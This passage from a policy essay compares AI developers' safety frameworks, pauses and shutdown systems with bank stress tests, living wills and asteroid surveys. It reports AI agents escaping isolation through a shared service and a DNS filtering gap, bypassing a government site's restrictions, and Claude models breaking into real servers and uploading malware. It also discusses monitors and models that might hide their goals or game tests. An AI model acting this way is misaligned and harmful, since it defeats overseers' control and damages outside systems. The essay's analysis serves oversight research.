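Coxon had predicted this sort of language. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but admit in private that they are afraid. Coxon left two months before receiving any shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so has little obvious financial reason to exaggerate. But outsiders can't check what executives say in private, and a company whose employees disagree can't present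 one researcher's estimate as its own view in a prospectus. Anthropic could have reported the range of estimates among its leaders, though its lawyers would have had reason to object.

Hubinger's post also counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits keeps everyone quiet. Hubinger leads the company's alignment research, so the post would be very useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, but Hubinger published it anyway. That fear probably has more influence on official documents, which lawyers review before release.

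### The warning and the business plan

Only about a fifth of the companies that Loughran and McDonald studied had named a pandemic or anything like it in their filings. SpaceX makes a similar omission. Its risk factors list pandemics, earthquakes and terrorism but not loss of control, the catastrophe closest to its own AI business. Anthropic passes the first of the four tests more convincingly than most of the companies that named pandemics, because its warning about models that conceal their objectives takes more knowledge to write than a stock list of hazards.

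The prospectus does less well on the third test, whether the outcome changes a decision or a budget. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which means having its models build better models, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The plan would have Claude do even more of the company's coding and research, although Anthropic's most specific warning about control is that Claude already does so much of it.

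Anthropic goes somewhat further than American Airlines did with its warning about disease. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a developer's work from within, whatever its rivals do. It would take the other steps in Amodei's proposal for slowing down only if the whole industry took them too. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion on hand. It would need years of growing revenue to pay the difference, so it could find a long pause very hard to afford.

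## Do AI developers' safety plans cover loss of control?

A developer's safety framework is a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Any promise about when the developer would stop building a model belongs there. Because a framework is supposed to guide decisions, while a prospectus only has to warn investors of a danger, the framework should be better evidence of who is responsible for the risk, what would change a decision and whether anyone has tested the response.

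### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, treats loss of control mainly as a problem of sabotage. Anthropic worries about models that people rely on heavily and that can reach sensitive systems, act on their own, and hide what they are doing. Such a model could do something irreversible that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. As in its prospectus, the company is most concerned for now that models working inside AI companies could tamper with their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

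Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not commit such sabotage. Anthropic itself plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how it monitors them. It expects to meet the standard it recommends to others but doesn't guarantee that it will, because future models may be able to detect tests and manipulate the results.

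Another threshold concerns AI that does AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In the company's example, the computing power behind new models triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. In July Anthropic revised the threshold to exclude cases in which AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If AI tools kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have halved, they would account for half of all progress, but no model would have crossed the threshold.

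The definition matters because Anthropic's promises to delay a model apply only beyond this threshold. A model might be able to sabotage safety tests well before it could replace every researcher at the company. For such a model, Anthropic promises analysis and monitoring, and says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but it doesn't commit to pausing.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decide whether each risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to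 judge its conclusions.

Anthropic (2026) has had trouble applying its thresholds. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already planned ahead by promising a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

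### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names loss of control and defines it almost as the European code does, as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI grades the danger in three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
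|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks but falls short of experts, and deceives people only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Does sustained work about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitors can't rule out that it is escaping control |

OpenAI says these tiers, except those for AI self-improvement, are exploratory and may change substantially. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including any incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. This threshold is sensible for catching early warnings, but it is far below a civilization-scale outcome.

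OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. This rule protects the public only from models that the company wants to deploy. The main model in the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the older of the company's two policies, covers models still in development. If a model reaches the level OpenAI calls Critical, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

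### Five developers and the four tests

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also assesses the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind has added misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework, and Meta's includes provisions on loss of control. xAI's 2025 framework listed loss of control as one of its two main kinds of risk. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, left loss of control out of the risk factors in its prospectus.

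| | Names it | Who decides | What would change a decision | Tested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, mainly as sabotage | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Promises delay only for models past the research threshold, and only in certain competitive situations | Not shown |
| OpenAI | Yes, in three tiers | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unacceptable risk stops deployment, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development | Yes, and an automatic shutdown failed in September 2026 |
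| Google DeepMind | Yes, as misalignment | Unclear who could stop a release against executives' wishes | Has thresholds, but not measurable ones | Not shown |
| Meta | Yes | Not shown | Has thresholds, but not measurable ones | Not shown |
| xAI | Yes, in 2025 | Not shown | No procedure links a crossed threshold to a release decision | Not shown |

All five pass the first test, a much better record than listed companies had on pandemics, but they do worse on the third. If nobody can measure a threshold, managers under pressure to release a model have room to decide that it hasn't reached that threshold. xAI's plan sets no consequence even for a clear breach.

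### The institute's grades

The index covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. These are the average grades that bear most closely on loss of control:

| Company | Existential safety | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
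| Google DeepMind | D | C | C |
| Meta | F | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The grade for existential safety reflects a company's strategy for preventing AI from destroying humanity, its research on the problem, and how it monitors and controls its own models. Every company that got better than an F for its framework got a lower grade for existential safety. Reviewers doubted, for example, that studying a model's inner workings or reading its reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention".

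The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these dangers and organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. It also chose the indicators and gathered the evidence for the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, although that counts toward information sharing, not existential safety. The reviewers assigned the grades, but several of them, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long warned about AI. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a D+ reflects broad agreement or a compromise between a B and an F. The ranking is probably more reliable than the letter grades, since the same people judged all nine companies.

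Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey about their practices: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Anthropic denies that it has retreated. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its commitment to scaling AI safely had not changed, and that its safeguards prevent the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause. The claim about safeguards was hard to defend even then, because Anthropic had already begun disclosing break-ins by its own models.

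### How pauses came to depend on rivals

Anthropic promised in its first framework, published in 2023, that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Other developers made similar promises. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, listed conditions for halting development among the shared features of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

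In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced its promise with a rewritten policy. It argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

In two situations, Anthropic now promises to delay a model that has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, with strong evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

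Neither condition is likely to be met. Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely, so clear evidence of a large lead would be rare. And if four rivals are about to build such models, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there is only a 24% chance that all four can. In the other 76% of cases, at least one can't, which is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. No promise to delay covers what is probably the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

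Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. But a promise isn't worth much if the company would abandon it under pressure, and it may be better for outsiders to know in advance that it would.

The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cite competitors as the reason. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI's "third phase" and IPO-day priorities* quotes Anthropic as writing that this option would be "good for the world" because it would let society and alignment research keep up. But the institute says a pause would take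 effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first or said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still lacked those details. It proposed pacing development through joint action by the leading companies and government measures, and promised specific proposals "soon".

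### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI then did something that its public statements had not required. It paused twice without waiting for anyone else.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had got around their isolation controls by writing files to an internal service for managing software components. The agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on July 4, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

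In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. It cited the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. This is good evidence for the framework, because a threshold written in advance helped change what the company did.

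The new precautions also cost money. OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to its stronger models. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

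On September 20, less than five weeks after the announcement, another research model reached the internet. An agent working on a search task had failed to open a search engine directly. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

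OpenAI detected the problem but did not stop it promptly. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July proved insufficient.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It added blocks at two independent layers and decided to abandon the run that had produced the escape and start a new one. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

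These pauses show that a developer can stop for days or weeks to repair a fault. They are weaker evidence that one would stop for months while rivals caught up, as the older pledges implied. It is also hard to tell how much developers gave up by pausing. OpenAI says its security work has caused great expense and delay. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that the company was also short of computing power in September and had closed new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A pause in training may have freed some computing power for customers. In the same month, Altman was discussing with employees whether rivals might join a voluntary pause.

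### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping models. *Control Room* explains that the system connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. The models also stop if the system itself breaks down.

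The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the model. In a repeat of September 20, the alert might take 15 minutes, a person might take three more to see it, and the staff might use their full 30 minutes to investigate. The model would then stop after about 49 minutes instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI has also arranged for a job to stop automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. If that works, the model would stop in under 16 minutes, and detection would take nearly all of that time.

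OpenAI described the wider plan on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can find gaps first. A model must pass a safety review before employees use it in their daily work, and another before release. In July, the institute's report had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins.

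A model could do the most damage to the company's own controls during internal use, because the models employees use can reach the internet and the company's messaging system, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI writes that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm, but it relies more on alignment and monitoring at this stage because the model is no longer isolated. The model has passed more tests by then, and OpenAI monitors all of its output. This approach still assumes that the tests are accurate, and Anthropic has warned investors that such tests may become less accurate.

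OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nuclear and aviation companies already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring similar safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case would make OpenAI write down its assumptions, which would help outsiders check them, but it would be less useful if only OpenAI judged whether the argument was good enough. At Shoreham, a licensing board heard the utility's opponents and found a flaw in the utility's legal powers.

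### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, a configuration error in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic or its partners told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but the error had connected them to the real internet. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic initially disclosed three cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The models had scanned public addresses and entered real servers, and one had uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python code. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four cases.

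In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved in a misaligned way by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The assessment is unusually frank for a company about to sell shares, since Anthropic could have blamed only the configuration error. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it could have missed concealment that its methods were unable to detect.

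北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the configuration of some training environments and paused training it considered unnecessary. Anthropic later resumed external cybersecurity testing with new controls, including security requirements for the evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Moving 150 engineers changes a budget, so Anthropic passes the third test more clearly here than its policy would suggest.

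### Prevention and response

The companies have published mostly about preventing loss of control, through alignment research, tests of what models can do, isolation, and monitoring for signs of trouble. They have published much less about how they would respond once they started losing control.

Anthropic's 21-page scaling policy covers thresholds, risk reports and reviews in detail but has no procedure for stopping a model that has escaped. The company deals with incidents in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet a legal requirement. That framework also names sabotage and loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework has about two pages on incident response, and the steps would apply equally well to a data leak. Staff assess the event, investigate its cause, contain it and decide whether they must report it to the authorities. Afterward they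 may review what they learned "if needed".

Control Room is the most concrete response measure that any of the five has described, and the only one with a measured speed. It works on OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop copies that a model had made on other people's machines, as in the data center scenario at the start. OpenAI would need to find the copies and persuade or compel other companies to shut them down. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy explains who would do this or with what authority.

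Responding to a loss of control also means telling outsiders quickly, and developers' record on this is poor. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. With a more dangerous model, a three-month delay would be far too long for anyone else to help contain it.

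The companies may have better plans that they don't publish. OpenAI refers to a fuller incident response plan, and companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a model could learn them from public documents. But a company could safely report that it had rehearsed its response to a model's escape with cloud providers and a government agency, and say how long it took to shut down the copies. A list of response teams, like BP's list of ships, is weak evidence of readiness until the teams have practiced on a case that extends beyond the company's own computers.

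### Foresight or incidents?

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI says its new measures are part of a general tightening as models improve, not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident. This is partly true, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had foreseen the general danger and had people working on it. OpenAI had written the Critical threshold before Astra approached it, and was already monitoring its internal coding agents and its largest training runs. Anthropic was writing sabotage reports months before its models broke into others' servers.

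Most measures to contain or stop a model came later. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored every training run that used tools, and its research computers shared services through which agents could reach the internet. It isolated them after one escape and closed a DNS gap after another. It was also still using a safety policy that, it said in August, was mostly from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Axios reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the policy.

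On this evidence, the companies included loss of control in their documents because they foresaw it, but they did most of the practical work on containing it in response to incidents. They were at least quicker to respond than Britain was after Exercise Cygnus, since OpenAI changed its research systems within weeks. A better comparison is South Korea, which used what it learned from MERS to prepare for a worse disease.

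South Korea could learn this way because its first outbreak was small. The AI companies have been similarly lucky so far. When an agent got out to ask a chatbot some questions, OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown didn't work, but it had two and a half hours to stop the agent by hand.

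## What has brought neglected catastrophes into planning elsewhere?

OpenAI and Anthropic did most of their practical work on containment after their models had reached real systems. Lawmakers and regulators in other fields have tried to make organizations prepare sooner. They have required banks to work out what would make them fail and to write plans for closing themselves down. The US Congress has ordered one agency to find dangerous asteroids and others to assess the worst threats to civilization.

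### Working back from failure

An ordinary stress test starts from a scenario, such as a recession. A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. In December 2008, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) proposed requiring firms to run reverse stress tests. *FSA plans reverse stress tests* reported that the regulator thought firms' existing tests were too weak to prevent another Northern Rock, the mortgage lender that had suffered a run in 2007. Firms assumed that any market disruption would be short, and most had not seriously questioned their own business models.

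The FSA published its final rules in 2009, and they took effect in December 2010. The PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010) requires a bank or insurer to identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, judge how likely they are, and reduce the risk if it is higher than the firm is willing to accept. A firm counts as failing once the market loses confidence in it, which may happen long before it runs out of money. Banks could no longer comply using only the mild scenarios that Haldane had heard about at the seminar, because the rule requires scenarios in which the bank fails.

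Suppose a bank has £6 billion of capital and £50 billion of risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk). Its capital ratio is 12%. The managers believe that other banks would stop dealing with it if the ratio fell below 8%, so they expect it to fail if it loses more than £2 billion.

The bank has lent £10 billion against offices and shops. In an ordinary stress test, the regulator might tell it to assume losses of 6% on these loans. That would cost £600 million and leave the ratio at 10.8%, so the bank would pass. In a reverse test, the managers ask what could cost the bank £2 billion. A 20% loss on the property loans would do it, and so would a 12% loss combined with an £800 million fall in interest income.

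Next, the managers add up what they could save or raise in response. If they could save £300 million by canceling dividends and raise £500 million of capital by selling a business, the bank could survive losses of up to £2.8 billion. But if every possible buyer is in trouble too, the bank can't sell the business and the limit drops to £2.3 billion. In *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011), the Financial Services Authority asks for scenarios in which the firm fails even after taking every action now available to it. Finally, the managers consider what they could change today. If they cut the property loans to £6 billion, a 20% loss would cost £1.2 billion instead of £2 billion.

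The same method works for a run on the bank. If customers can withdraw £40 billion on demand and the bank can raise £10 billion in a day, it fails if they withdraw more than a quarter of the money at once. The managers would then want to know whether a quarter of it belongs to customers who might all panic for the same reason.

The guidance lets firms rank their scenarios by likelihood instead of giving each one a probability, which makes the method useful for events that nobody can estimate well. The board or senior management must approve the exercise, and the FSA can require specific measures if the firm's own are inadequate. But the FSA promised not to use the results directly to raise a firm's capital requirements. That promise probably encourages candor, since a bank that expected a penalty for each weakness it found would look less hard, but it also makes it easier for the bank to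 leave those weaknesses unfixed.

### Did the tests change decisions?

In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, surveyed 54 banks in 24 countries, and between two-thirds and three-quarters reported running reverse stress tests. Its *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) calls this surprising because few regulators required the tests. When the banks chose the five main uses of all their stress tests, not just reverse ones, 96% included business and capital planning, but only 30% included strategic decisions. One bank's board turned down a property investment because of a stress test, and another bank lowered its limit on lending to oil and gas companies. The survey doesn't name either bank or link either decision to a reverse test.

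British regulators were less impressed by smaller firms. The FCA's *IFPR implementation observations* (2023), a review of investment firms by one of the FSA's successors, found that only a few used stress tests effectively to decide how much money to hold in reserve, and that many would not consider closing down in an orderly way until they had too little money left to do it.

In 2024, New Zealand's central bank had 13 banks start from a breach of their minimum capital requirements and work out what could cause it. To reach a breach, the banks had to assume harsher conditions than those in the regulator's own scenarios (Good Returns, *Banks asses what stressors could destroy capital buffers*, 2024). *Exploring vulnerabilities through reverse stress testing* (Adams-Kane, 2024) reports that several banks found a combination of events to be the most likely cause. The banks said the exercise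 had helped them identify risks and plan their recovery, though they were saying this to their regulator.

In the largest recent exercise, the European Central Bank told 110 euro area banks in 2026 to each find a geopolitical crisis that would cut its capital ratio by at least three percentage points (*Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*). The banks could not assume any new government support, so they could not improve their results by expecting a rescue.

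The ECB learned most from the banks' mistakes. Some banks needed extraordinarily severe shocks to reach the target. Such a bank may be very safe, or its model may barely respond to shocks, a fault Aikman suspects in ordinary stress tests. Several banks lost a great deal of capital in their scenarios but hardly any cash, although the two usually run short together in a crisis. Many banks also planned the same responses. About 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new lending, and 40% would sell loans or other assets. Assets are much harder to sell when that many banks are selling at once, which a bank planning alone would probably miss.

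But the ECB's test was milder than the British rule. A loss of three percentage points is only slightly worse than the median in past European banking crises, and a well-capitalized bank would survive it. The ECB said weaknesses in a bank's work could affect one part of its capital requirement, but it has not yet shown that any bank changed its lending as a result.

Aikman, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre, wants more use of reverse tests because regulators have to ask what it would take to break the whole system. He also points out that a supervisor who finds a weak banking system is admitting to having allowed it. When the International Monetary Fund, which doesn't supervise banks, ran its own test in October 2020, about 30% of the world's most important banks fell below a capital ratio of 8%. Reverse tests force banks to describe a disaster and have senior people approve the description,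 but the evidence that they change what banks do is much weaker.

### Living wills

A resolution plan, or living will, sets out what should happen after a bank fails, which is where a reverse stress test ends. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in the United States after the 2008 crisis, required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to submit one to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The company has to explain how it could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system, including which parts could be sold, where the cash would come from, and how payments and other vital services would continue.

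In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that plans were not credible or could not support an orderly bankruptcy at five large banks, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon (Federal Reserve, 2016). The banks had until October 1 to fix the faults or face stricter rules, according to JD Supra. Both agencies had to reject a bank's plan before it faced this threat. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs avoided it because only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's plan and only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions*.

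Four of the five banks satisfied the regulators on the second attempt. Wells Fargo did not, and in December 2016 the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It submitted an acceptable plan a few months later, although no disaster had happened in the meantime. The bank changed its plan because the regulators had read it, found it inadequate and limited the bank's business until the plan improved. Nobody had done this with Alyeska's or BP's oil spill plans.

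### Two failures in March 2023

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank showed how much the system left out. A 2018 law had raised the general threshold for holding companies' living wills to $250 billion in assets, and the bank's parent company had a little over $200 billion. The bank had to file a separate plan with the FDIC, and it submitted its first in December 2022, three months before it failed.

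On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Many of these customers were technology start-ups that shared the same investors and heard the same warnings. Most of their money was above the deposit insurance limit. California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10 and put the FDIC in charge, but the FDIC could not find a buyer over the weekend. The government then used an emergency exception to protect every depositor, although shareholders lost their money.

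The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers first. When their models showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, they changed the assumptions instead of reducing the risk. Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses but did not do enough to make the bank fix them, which shows that a power to reject bad plans doesn't help much if staff are slow to use it.

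Credit Suisse, by contrast, was large enough to fall under the full system, and the Swiss authorities had a plan ready. Under the plan, they could have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new capital. Instead, on March 19, 2023, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, with a government guarantee against some of the losses and a large supply of emergency cash. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterward that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

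The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, reviewed the case later that year. It concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative and that the international approach was still sound, but that some problems needed more work, including the legal difficulties of converting bonds held in other countries. The minister and the board could both be right, because officials may be afraid to use a plan that is workable on paper for the first time, over a weekend, on a bank of global importance.

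The FDIC responded to the American failures by demanding more from banks' plans, but in June 2026 it proposed to reverse much of this, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). The proposal would cut the required information by more than half and exempt more banks. Seay (2026) quotes the complaint that the present system produces "lengthy narrative plans" instead of the facts the agency needs. KPMG reports that the FDIC has already excused the banks covered by this rule from filing in October 2026 and in 2027.

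A related proposal would reward banks for rehearsing a sale. To sell a failed bank quickly, the FDIC has to give bidders a data room, an online collection of the bank's records. A bank that passed a test of filling one would pay 0.5 basis points (0.005 percentage points) less for deposit insurance, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. A bank that pays premiums on $100 billion would save $5 million a year. A tested data room would probably have helped more in March 2023 than another hundred pages of description. But the test would be voluntary, and a badly run bank might skip it and pay the higher premium.

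It is hard to tell whether the FDIC is removing useless paperwork or forgetting the last crisis. The largest banks still have to file resolution plans under Dodd-Frank. The FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the regulators found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones. The plans may have improved since 2016, but no bank of that size has had to use one.

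### Counting asteroids

The United States began looking systematically for dangerous asteroids without having suffered a disaster. In July 1994, pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some larger than Earth. In 1998, NASA accepted Congress's goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer wide within ten years. An asteroid that size could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world.

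Astronomers can estimate what share of large asteroids they have found without knowing the total. Suppose a new telescope detects 200 large asteroids without using the existing catalog, and 180 are already in it. The catalog is then probably about 90% complete, though the true figure is lower if some asteroids are hard for every telescope to see. NASA reached the goal around 2010, a few years late, according to estimates of this kind. None of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

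In 2005, Congress set a harder target: finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 meters wide by the end of 2020. One of these could destroy a large city and its surroundings. NASA had found only about 40% by the deadline, and still fewer than half by 2025. Congress had set the target without providing enough money for the telescopes the search needed.

Yet the missed target was useful because anyone could calculate the shortfall. NASA's spending on the problem rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, when its inspector general criticized the agency for leaving one official to run a loose collection of projects and warned that it would miss the deadline. In 2016, NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office to run the whole effort. The agency has since been building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find most of the remaining asteroids.

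NASA has also tested a response. On September 26, 2022, its DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters wide that orbits a larger one and posed no danger to Earth. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened it by about 32 minutes.

DART cannot replace the survey, because a small push takes years to move an asteroid far enough. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second, the asteroid will be roughly 300 kilometers from its expected position after a year and 3,000 kilometers after ten, though the change in its orbit can increase these distances. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometers, so a mission launched a year before the impact would probably be too late. DART also hit a target that its engineers had studied for years, and another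 asteroid might break up or respond less to the collision. Even so, NASA has measured how well its method works on a real asteroid of the relevant size, which is much better evidence of its readiness than a list of equipment.

### The assessment of 2024

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), and it separately covers human extinction. The Act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of these risks over the next 30 years.

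RAND carried out the assessment, which Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) published in October 2024, nearly two years after the Act became law. They examined the six hazards above, from AI to supervolcanoes, and judged that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. Comparing the hazards helps readers see which ones people can make less likely and which, like supervolcanic eruptions, they can only prepare for, for example by storing food.

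The Act also required officials to follow the assessment with a strategy for protecting the public in a catastrophe, and then to test that strategy in an exercise. If they did both, the United States would have a plan that someone is responsible for and has rehearsed. The available evidence does not show whether officials have taken either step, or whether any budget has changed as a result.

The difference from the asteroid survey probably begins with what Congress asked for. NASA had to find a set share of a certain kind of object by a deadline, which it could not do without telescopes. Homeland Security could meet its first obligation by delivering a document. Responsibility for reducing the risks is also split among many departments, with health officials handling pandemics and the military and diplomats handling nuclear war. The secretary of homeland security can ask them for information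 but can't set their budgets, much as HHS could not direct other departments in Crimson Contagion. Asteroids are the exception among the six hazards because one agency already had the job, a target and its own money before the Act passed.

The Act is also recent. The asteroid survey took about 12 years to reach its first target, and a strategy covering six hazards could reasonably take more than two years to produce results.

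### Owners, targets and opponents

| | Owner | Measurable target | Power to reject the work | Rehearsed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
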